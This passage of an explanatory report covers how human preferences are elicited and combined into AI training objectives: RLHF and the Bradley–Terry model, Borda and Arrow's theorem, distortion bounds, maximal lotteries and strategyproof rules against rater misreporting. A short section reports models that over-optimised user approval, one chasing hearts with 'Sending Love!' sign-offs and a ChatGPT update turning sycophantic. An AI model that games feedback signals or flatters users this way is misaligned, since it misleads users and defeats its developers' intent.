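# Eliciting and combining human preferences for AI objectives when asking changes what people prefer

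## How human preferences become an AI objective

An AI objective is whatever developers train or instruct a system to maximise or satisfy. The obvious objective for a chess program is to win. A chatbot that millions of people consult about homework, tax returns and medical symptoms has no such obvious objective, and its developers build much of its objective from people's judgments of its responses. Those judgments conflict, so someone has to decide how to combine them.

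Social choice theory and mechanism design both bear on that decision. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) describes its field as the study of collective decision procedures, including how individual inputs such as votes or preferences turn into a collective output. Mechanism design looks for rules under which honest answers serve people best, because people may otherwise have reasons to misreport their preferences. Work in both fields usually assumes that each person's preference is fixed before anyone asks about it. Experiments in psychology and survey research give reasons to doubt this assumption. If it is wrong, a developer who asks people what they want may change the preferences that the objective is meant to capture.

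### Why developers ask people at all

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a machine by trial and error, needs a reward, which is a number that goes up when the machine does well. Somebody has to supply the formula for that number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The formula would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to know how to write one that does. A rough formula is often worse than it looks, because the robot can learn to score well on it without producing anything a person would call a scrambled egg.

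Yet a person watching the robot can easily see whether the egg is cooking as it should. People recognise good behaviour much more readily than they can define it, and learning from feedback uses this ability. Christiano's team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, though they had no clear idea how to write a reward for it by hand. Good behaviour is even harder to define for language. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that judgments of a good answer rest on tacit knowledge and fine trade-offs that nobody can fully spell out.

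Developers write down part of the objective. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public document of background values and explicit rules that the company uses in training and evaluation. But written rules leave gaps that human judgment fills. For instance, under the Spec, the model should fulfil requests from across the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that this instruction allows many readings, which would rank the same answers differently.

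### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method for turning judgments into an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its four-step procedure, which comes after some initial training on answers that people had written, is still the standard template.

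In a paired comparison, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Christiano's contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers excluded the pairs that contractors could not compare. Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking saves effort because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

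People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a system might give. Developers therefore train a neural network, called a **reward model**, that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It then had to score unrated answers to prompts that no contractor had seen. Halpern and colleagues also generalize from the people who happened to do the rating to everyone who will use the system.

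**The Bradley–Terry formula.** A comparison says which answer won, and the reward model needs a score for each. The link between the two is an assumption that statisticians had been using since 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The right side depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo system in chess likewise uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

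To fit the model, developers adjust the network so that it gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Each comparison adds a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, in which case training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

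The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, which overestimates their reliability. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so that no choice is ever more than 95% certain. The formula also doesn't distinguish indecision from disagreement, which is harder to correct. A figure of 73% could describe one person who wavers, or a hundred people of whom 73 firmly want one answer and 27 just as firmly want the other, and the fitted score would be the same.

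**Policy optimisation.** The developers now train the language model (the "policy", in the jargon of reinforcement learning) to produce answers with high scores. Halpern and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model that training started from. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. Without the penalty, the model tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

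In the ideal case this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, people split 73 to 27 between them. With $\beta = 1$ the more popular answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, which reproduces the split. With $\beta = 5$ it becomes about 148 times as likely, and the system gives it more than 99 times in 100. Raising $\beta$, which looks like a technical detail, has turned a modest majority among the raters into near-uniform behaviour.

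The algorithms for this last step have changed since 2022. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) names PPO, which Ouyang's team used, and the newer GRPO as typical choices. It also describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, though less visibly.

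Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Fitting one score to everybody's choices is itself a way of combining preferences, and it resembles an old voting rule, the Borda count.

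### Surveys, consultations and hearts

Developers also ask the public directly. In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person ranked four candidate answers per prompt, for up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, and explained the rankings. Where the rankings disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for model behavior, researchers used an AI model to help draft amendments. OpenAI staff then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, so the public's preferences changed the guidelines only where staff approved.

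In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this" and a negative one meant "avoid this". The size of the rating showed how much the participant cared, which a ranking cannot show.

Developers can also infer preferences from what users do instead of asking them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict when a user would put a heart on a chatbot's message, which users did for roughly 0.1% of messages. The team then combined this score with scores for helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test but was somewhat less helpful. The model signed off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the training pushed too hard for hearts.

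OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weight given to each signal shapes the models' behaviour. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal. ChatGPT became so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. The clicks expressed real approval, but they were a poor guide to what the company, or perhaps the users themselves on reflection, wanted from the system.

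### Five people and a dial

Suppose five people have to set how cautious an AI health assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0 it answers every medical question as directly as it can, and at 10 it sends nearly everyone to a doctor. (Hitzig and colleagues list caution against helpfulness among the trade-offs people weigh when they judge a chatbot's answers.) The five people have ideal points of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. The mean of the ideal points is 5.4 and the median is 5.

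A *preference* is a person's ranking of the options, or a numerical valuation of them when the strength of the preference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, in which a person puts X above Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without mentioning mental states, but most economists did not adopt this definition. It would not suit this report, because if a preference is simply a choice, nobody can choose against their preference, and it makes no sense to ask whether an answer was sincere.

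In mechanism design, a person's *type* is the private information they hold. Here that is mainly their preference, which in the example is their ideal point. A *report* is the answer the person gives, which may differ from their type. For example, the person whose ideal point is 9 might say 10. *Elicitation* is any procedure that collects reports, such as a survey, an interview, a vote, a paired comparison or logging clicks in the background.

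An *aggregation rule* turns many reports into one decision, ranking or objective, for example by taking the mean or the median of the five numbers. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, distinguishes rules that pick a single winner from rules that return a complete ranking. A reward model is the second kind because it scores every answer.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* as a system in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). The design therefore includes which messages people may send, as well as the rule. Asking the five people for a number and asking them to vote on whether to move the dial up from 5 are different mechanisms, even though the people and their ideal points are the same. In RLHF, the message is usually just a choice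 between two answers, and the outcome is a trained model.

### Private and partly observed valuations

A designer can be ignorant of people's valuations in two ways, which call for different remedies. A valuation is private when the person knows it and the designer does not. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a popular account of mechanism design, gives the example of a piano sale. Erika and Peter each know what the piano is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Either could state their figure at once, but Erika gains by overstating hers and Peter by understating his, so the designer has to consider incentives.

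A valuation is partly observed when the designer has to infer it from a few noisy choices, even if people aren't hiding anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a user's copying of an answer as the result of both liking it and bothering to act on it. Suppose that 60% of users like an answer and one in twenty of those copies it. Then only 3% of users copy the answer, and more than half of the other 97% liked it too. Better statistics can help with this, but they help less when the behaviour itself is misleading. For example, a smart pantry in *Aggregation* records someone eating Doritos every evening and concludes that they want Doritos, when the person would rather eat better and keeps giving in to habit.

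Most feedback for AI systems is incomplete and may also be strategic. A contractor's two clicks reveal only part of their view, and the contractor may have reasons to click in a particular way.

### What has to be true of the person who answers

Either kind of ignorance still leaves something definite for the designer to find out. For a report to stand in for a preference in the way the theories need, three things have to hold:

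1. The person has a preference about the options.
2. The preference is the same before and after the question.
3. The report is honest.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's ICML machine-learning conference, find similar assumptions implicit in RLHF: that each person has a preference about an answer, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the true signal. They accept that this is a fair approximation for many tasks, especially where one answer is plainly better. They doubt it for harder judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive, which are also the cases where a developer most needs to know what people think.

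People may not have a preference between two options. Economists commonly assume that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people could do neither when comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. A survey that makes people choose between the two will still collect answers from those who have no preference.

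The health assistant is a milder case of the same thing. Suppose one of the five answers 5. The designer receives the same number whether the person has held that view for years or has never thought about the matter and chose the middle of the scale. The number is also the same if the person came in at 3 and a line in the question about missed diagnoses changed their mind, or if they want a different setting and have worked out that saying 5 is the way to get it.

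## Aggregation rules and what each one counts

Even if everyone answers honestly and nobody's preferences change, someone still has to choose an aggregation rule, and two rules can give different results from the same reports. Say a user tells the health assistant about a three-day headache, and the developers are comparing three answers. Answer A goes straight to the likely causes. Answer B is more guarded and recommends seeing a doctor. Answer C is B with a page of disclaimers. Of the people the developers consult, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

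A wins if the rule counts first choices. It also wins if the rule holds a majority vote on each pair, because 55% prefer it to B and the same 55% prefer it to C. The **Borda count**, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, instead averages each answer's share of the vote against the others:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
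| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

B wins, because everyone ranks it first or second while 45% rank A last. But if the developers drop C, which is nobody's favourite, A beats B by 55 to 45, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Arrow's theorem

It would be nice to have a rule without such oddities. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with at least three options and at least two people, no rule has all of these properties:

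1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It returns a complete ranking without cycles, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
3. If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too (*unanimity*).
4. The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

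In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat the loss function that guides training as an implicit aggregation rule, so Arrow's theorem applies even if developers never meant to choose one. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is always complete and free of cycles. Developers can fit a reward model to any set of comparisons, and no single rater dictates the result. RLHF gives up Arrow's independence condition. If the 45% in the example moved C from second place to last, A's Borda score would rise to 0.775 and A would overtake B, even though nobody had changed how they ranked A against B.

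### Why reward learning ranks answers by Borda score

The link between RLHF and Borda can be proved in a few steps. For a fixed prompt, let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$. The developers draw the answers they compare from a distribution $D$. The Borda score of $y$ is the average of $P(y \succ z)$ over answers $z$ drawn from $D$, counting $y$ against itself as a tie.

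Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means adjusting the scores until no small change would reduce the total penalty. For the score of $y$, Halpern and colleagues show that this point comes when

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[P(y \succ z)\right]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. The left side is the average share of the vote that the fitted model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the Borda score. The predicted share always increases with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

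In the headache example, with all pairs compared equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when 45% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does. The fit only has to match B's average across the two comparisons, where these errors cancel. If the language model initially gave A and B equally often, optimisation with $\beta = 5$ would make B about 14 times as likely as A.

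Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extended it to DPO, which skips the reward model. The proof assumes that the developers know the true shares for every pair and that each answer's score can vary freely, but neither assumption quite holds in practice.

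Developers who adopt Borda by accident get a rule that tends to pick compromises that few people strongly oppose. Many would want this from a system that serves everyone, but the usual complaint is that Borda prefers bland answers to distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Developers can also stop using Borda without noticing. Halpern and colleagues point out that many collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as noise. The fitted model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so what looks like a data-cleaning step makes A the winner again.

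### Which answers get compared

Suppose the developers keep C instead of dropping it, and draw both answers in each pair independently from the language model. B's share of the vote is 45 percentage points higher than A's against C, but 5 points lower against any other answer. So B wins if C makes up more than a tenth of the model's output, and A wins if it makes up less. The result therefore depends on how often the model happens to produce a padded answer, which isn't evidence of what people want.

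Near-duplicates, which language models often produce, cause the same trouble. If the sample contains A, B and C once each, B wins. If it instead contains one B, one C and nine paraphrases of A that people like equally, A wins because C is now only one of eleven answers. Nine paraphrases of B would also make A win, because they dilute C just as much.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and propose a correction. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the sample, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When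 a near-copy of the third answer is added, the two copies divide the space around that corner. The other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, so the learned rewards barely change.

They tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Ordinary reward learning scored romantic descriptions highest on the original data, and artistic ones highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards both times. The raters were simulated and the example was built to show the problem, so it gives little evidence of how often near-duplicates matter in practice. Someone also has to choose the measure of similarity that the correction uses. For the headache question, much of the disagreement is about whether an answer with an added warning is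 a near-copy of the original or a different answer.

Public leaderboards have a related problem. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes between pairs of them, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such a ranking can be very sensitive to which pairs users see.

### How a reward model can contradict everyone

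Borda at least ranks one answer above another when everyone prefers it. A real reward model may not, because it uses the same parameters to calculate every score from the answers' features, so it can't set each answer's score independently.

Here is a small example. A reward model scores answers on directness and warmth. All raters like warmth a little. Directness matters much more to them, and 73% like it while 27% dislike it. The developers collect three comparisons:

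- One answer is 1 point more direct and 1 point less warm than the other. The 73% choose it.
- One answer is 2 points more direct and 2 points warmer. The same 73% choose it.
- Two answers are equally direct, and one is 0.1 points warmer. Everyone chooses the warmer one.

A share of 73% corresponds to a score gap of 1. The first two comparisons fit perfectly if directness is worth 0.75 per point and warmth is worth −0.25. The third comparison raises the value of warmth, but only slightly, because the two answers differ so little in warmth. With equal numbers of votes on all three comparisons, warmth ends up at about −0.17, so the model gives the lower score to an answer that every rater preferred.

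Halpern and colleagues give a general theorem to this effect for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It covers a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and later work extended it to richer reward models. Raters rarely agree perfectly, so developers may seldom see this exact failure. Still, every standard voting rule passes the test, and the reward model fails it because of the same property that lets it score answers nobody has rated.

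### What one comparison per person leaves out

Arrow's conditions concern rankings, which don't record how strongly people feel. If a developer could measure everyone's *utility*, meaning how much each answer is worth to them on a common scale, the developer could choose the answer with the highest average utility. Comparisons don't provide enough information to do this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may lose information that would have shown them how to afford college.

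The Bradley–Terry curve flattens out, so votes underweight strong preferences. Suppose 20% of people prefer X to Y by a gap of 5 and so choose it 99% of the time, while the other 80% prefer Y by a gap of 0.5 and choose it 62% of the time. X and Y each get about half the votes, as if everyone were indifferent, even though X is better by 0.6 on average. The strong preference is ten times the size of the weak one, but it moves the vote only about four times as far.

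**Distortion** measures how much this can cost. It is the highest average utility that was achievable, divided by the average utility that the rule delivers, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and let the chance of choosing $y$ over $z$ be $\sigma(\eta(u(y) - u(z)))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. With one comparison per person, they prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

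$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which approaches $\eta/2$ as $\eta$ grows. At $\eta = 5$ it is about 2.5, so even the best rule may deliver only 40% of the achievable average. To prove it, they imagine a small minority that values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, and a majority that values the special answer at 0 and everything else at a tiny amount. They set the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison splits evenly. The data then give no clue as to which answer is special, and any rule can only guess.

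Borda's worst-case distortion is between order $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$. At $\eta = 5$ it is at most about 6.4. The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices contain information about how strong a preference is. Someone who picks X 60% of the time evidently doesn't care much. If everyone always picked their favourite, mild and strong preferences would look the same.

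Gölz and colleagues also found that distortion under RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$ once training includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. In their example, raters nearly always compare two answers with a third that the model hardly ever produces. The scores reflect how each fares against the third answer, so the developer learns little from them about which of the two is better. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the original model gives. When the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has distortion of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This result is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's output than for those who reuse old data from another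 model.

Asking each person a second question reveals much more. When the vote between X and Y is even, for example, repeating the question can tell disagreement from indecision, because two committed camps will repeat their answers, while undecided people will switch about half the time. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version for people whose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but it can't show how unequally that utility is spread. Two comparisons per person, or one that lets people say their preference is strong, are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

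The first of these findings is consistent with the distortion bound because Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They scale everyone's weights to the same overall length, which excludes people who care more about everything, and they let the researcher pose any comparison. Their practical lesson is to record which answers came from the same person, which is easy to do, though preference datasets often discard this information. The record helps only if the aggregation rule looks for patterns within each person's answers. Standard RLHF doesn't, so asking its raters more questions leaves the lower bound in place.

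### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to stop asking for a ranking. If three equal groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so any single winner would lose to another option by two to one.

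A **maximal lottery** gives each answer a probability instead. The *margin* of $y$ over $z$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against any other lottery is zero or more. One always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a symmetric game where two players each pick an answer and the margin is the payoff. For the three groups, it gives each answer a probability of one-third. In the headache example, A beats both other answers, so the lottery always picks A, and dropping C does not change the result.

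*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model, usually by having it compete with versions of itself, instead of fitting one score per answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the lower bound exactly, whichever pairs the raters see. Because the trained model wins at least half its comparisons with the best possible model, the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve limits how much worse it can be. The bound for Borda contains a square because its proof uses this argument twice.

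The main objection is to the randomness. A lottery may treat people fairly before the draw, but each user has to live with one answer. Two patients with the same headache could receive different advice, and nobody could give them a reason for the difference. In the three-group case, two-thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative to whatever was drawn. Language models already vary their answers, which is welcome for a poem or a list of names but much harder to defend for a medical dose. When there is no cycle, the lottery offers no compromise, and 45% of people get their last choice every time.

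If the system knows something about its users, it can give different groups different answers. Suppose half of users value only X and half value only Y. Any single lottery over X and Y gives them an average utility of one-half, while a system that can tell the groups apart can give everyone a utility of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal distortion bound to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. But the developer has to name the groups in advance, and giving each group the answers it prefers may reinforce what its members already believe, which is a greater concern for political questions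 than for coffee.

### Who influences the trained model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, asked how much each rater affects the result. They found that a model trained with RLHF affects each person's welfare, averaged over all the questions it is asked, exactly as if someone had picked one of each question's raters at random and followed that rater's choice. A rater who supplied 5% of the labels on each kind of question has 5% of the influence. If a few people did most of the medical labelling, they have most of the influence on medical questions.

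The result assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features and that users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw. It also applies only to a model that chooses between answers with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry fit assigns. If developers optimise harder by raising $\beta$, the model moves away from proportional influence and toward whichever side scores higher. The equality holds only on average, so the model can still favour the minority's answer to a particular question, as in the headache example.

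Proportional influence doesn't protect people with a lot at stake. A randomly chosen rater will usually belong to the majority, even when the majority barely cares and the minority cares intensely, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of average utility has no upper limit. They found no extreme losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. However, both RLHF and maximising average utility left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than if the model had chosen between the options at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone could prevent this, but average utility fell as the minimum rose, mostly because accommodating a small number of people greatly reduced the average.

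If influence follows the labels, choosing raters means choosing who gets a vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for consulting raters, each of which calls for different people. Raters may be there to extend the designers' own judgment, in which case the designers should hire people who agree with them. They may be there to provide evidence, which calls for people who know the subject. Or they may have authority of their own as a sample of the public, in which case they should be a random, representative sample. Many developers screen raters by checking their answers against a set of approved ones. This makes sense when raters are meant to copy the designers' judgment, but when they are meant to represent the public, it excludes people who disagree with the approved answers.

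## Why people misreport and which rules prevent it

The five people setting the health assistant's caution dial have ideal points of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. If they all report honestly and the developer takes the mean, the dial goes to 5.4. That is too low for the person at 9, who can raise it to 5.6 by reporting 10.

The others can do the same. Anyone who finds the result too low has a reason to report 10, and anyone who finds it too high has a reason to report 0. The exaggeration stops when the reports are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. Their mean is 5, which suits the person in the middle, and the other four are already at the limits of the scale. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes the general pattern. When people with different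 ideal points set one number by averaging, at most one of them reports a non-extreme value in equilibrium. The developer would see two camps of extremists, even though the five people's views are spread fairly evenly.

A rule is **strategyproof** if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In symbols, let $f$ be the rule, $\theta_i$ person $i$'s true type, $\theta_i'$ any other report they could make, and $\theta_{-i}$ everyone else's reports. Then for every person and every possible set of reports,

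$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})\big)$$

where $u_i$ is how much person $i$ values the outcome. Under such a rule people don't need to guess what others will report, because honesty is at least as good as anything else in every case.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Few rules pass this test. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins, if three conditions hold:

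1. At least three options can win.
2. People may rank the options in any order.
3. The rule picks a single winner from the rankings without using chance.

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because the only possible lie is to vote for the option one likes less. With three options, people can also misreport how they rank an option that has no chance of winning. In the headache example, the compromise answer B won the Borda count with a score of 0.725, against 0.55 for the direct answer A. The 55% who like A best could falsely report that they prefer the padded answer C to B. If enough of them did so to make up 36% of all raters, B's score would drop to 0.545 and A would win. An and Du point out that raters who understand standard reward learning can have a reason to misreport, because it ranks answers by Borda score.

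Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one person's report or allow only two outcomes. The best-known example is *random dictatorship*, which draws a person at random and follows their choice.

The theorem shows that under any other rule, someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. It doesn't show that these opportunities are common or that people would notice them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accepts that people may have less reason to manipulate when they don't know the rule or one another's preferences, but it compares relying on their ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

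### Why the median works on a single dial

If the developer takes the median of the five reports instead of the mean, the dial goes to 5. Either of the people at 8 and 9 can report anything from 5 upward without changing this, and a report below 5 would move the dial further from the setting they want. Similarly, either of the people at 2 and 3 can report anything up to 5 without changing the result, and a higher report would move the dial further from their preferred setting. The person at 5 already has what they want.

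This works for any set of ideal points as long as preferences are **single-peaked**, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes a setting less the further it is from that point in either direction. The economist Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis in 1980. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the median here because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings, so the second condition fails. For example, nobody whose ideal is 9 can prefer 3 to 5. Without this restriction, the person at 9 might prefer 3 to 5 because they think a half-cautious assistant is worse than either a frank one or a strict one. They could then report 3 and move the median from 5 to 3.

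The median ignores how far away the other reports are, which wastes information if the developer wants to know the average view. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* shows that some other strategyproof rules estimate the average more accurately. A developer can build such rules by adding fixed votes to the reports before taking the median. With fixed votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the five honest reports give a setting of 5, the same setting that averaging gave after everyone had exaggerated. This match between the median with honest reports and the average with exaggerated ones holds for any other ideal points too, which is an instance of the revelation principle.

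A common compromise is to drop the most extreme reports and average the rest. Dropping the 2 and the 9 leaves three reports with a mean of 5.33. But if the person at 8 reports 10, the rule drops the 10 instead of the 9, and the mean rises to 5.67. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) found, in theory and in experiments, that people keep exaggerating under such rules unless the trimming is extreme.

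### Objectives with several dimensions

An AI objective has many settings. If they can be combined in any way, and what a person wants for one doesn't depend on the others, the developer can take the median of people's reported preferences for each setting separately. But settings often conflict. For example, an answer can't be very short and also include every caveat.

Puppe and Rollmann show how this can reward misreporting when a rule uses the median. In their example, five people divide 100 units of money among three public projects, but they could also be dividing 100 points of weight among brevity, warmth and caution. The medians of their honest proposals are 10, 10 and 60. These add up to only 80, so the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One person's ideal is 20, 20 and 60. If that person reports 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling these up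 to 100 gives 20, 20 and 60.

Averaging is no safer against misreporting when preferences have several dimensions. The Moral Machine was an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers later proposed describing each participant by a list of weights, such as the importance of the victims' ages, and averaging the lists. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this proposal for a population with a majority and a minority, each with uniform views. Only the relative sizes of the averaged weights affect the car's decisions. Suppose the minority is a third of the population and its weights are at right angles to the majority's. If both groups report honestly, the minority wins about 30% of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. But the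 majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that if each group's report is its best reply to the other's, the majority wins every dispute.

### Strategyproof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training AI systems. Its model has $k$ raters. Each answer has $d$ known features, such as directness or warmth, and a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Each rater receives a fixed list of $n$ pairs of answers and chooses one answer from each pair, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Honest raters use their true weights. A strategic rater can choose other weights and answer every pair as a person with those weights would. Raters care about how the trained system behaves, and the developer wants the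 system with the highest average reward across raters.

Suppose Ann cares only about an answer's first feature and Ben only about its second. A balanced answer scores ½ on both features, and another scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins, 1 to ¾ in total. But if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the balanced answer's reported total falls to ½ and the other answer wins. Ann's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

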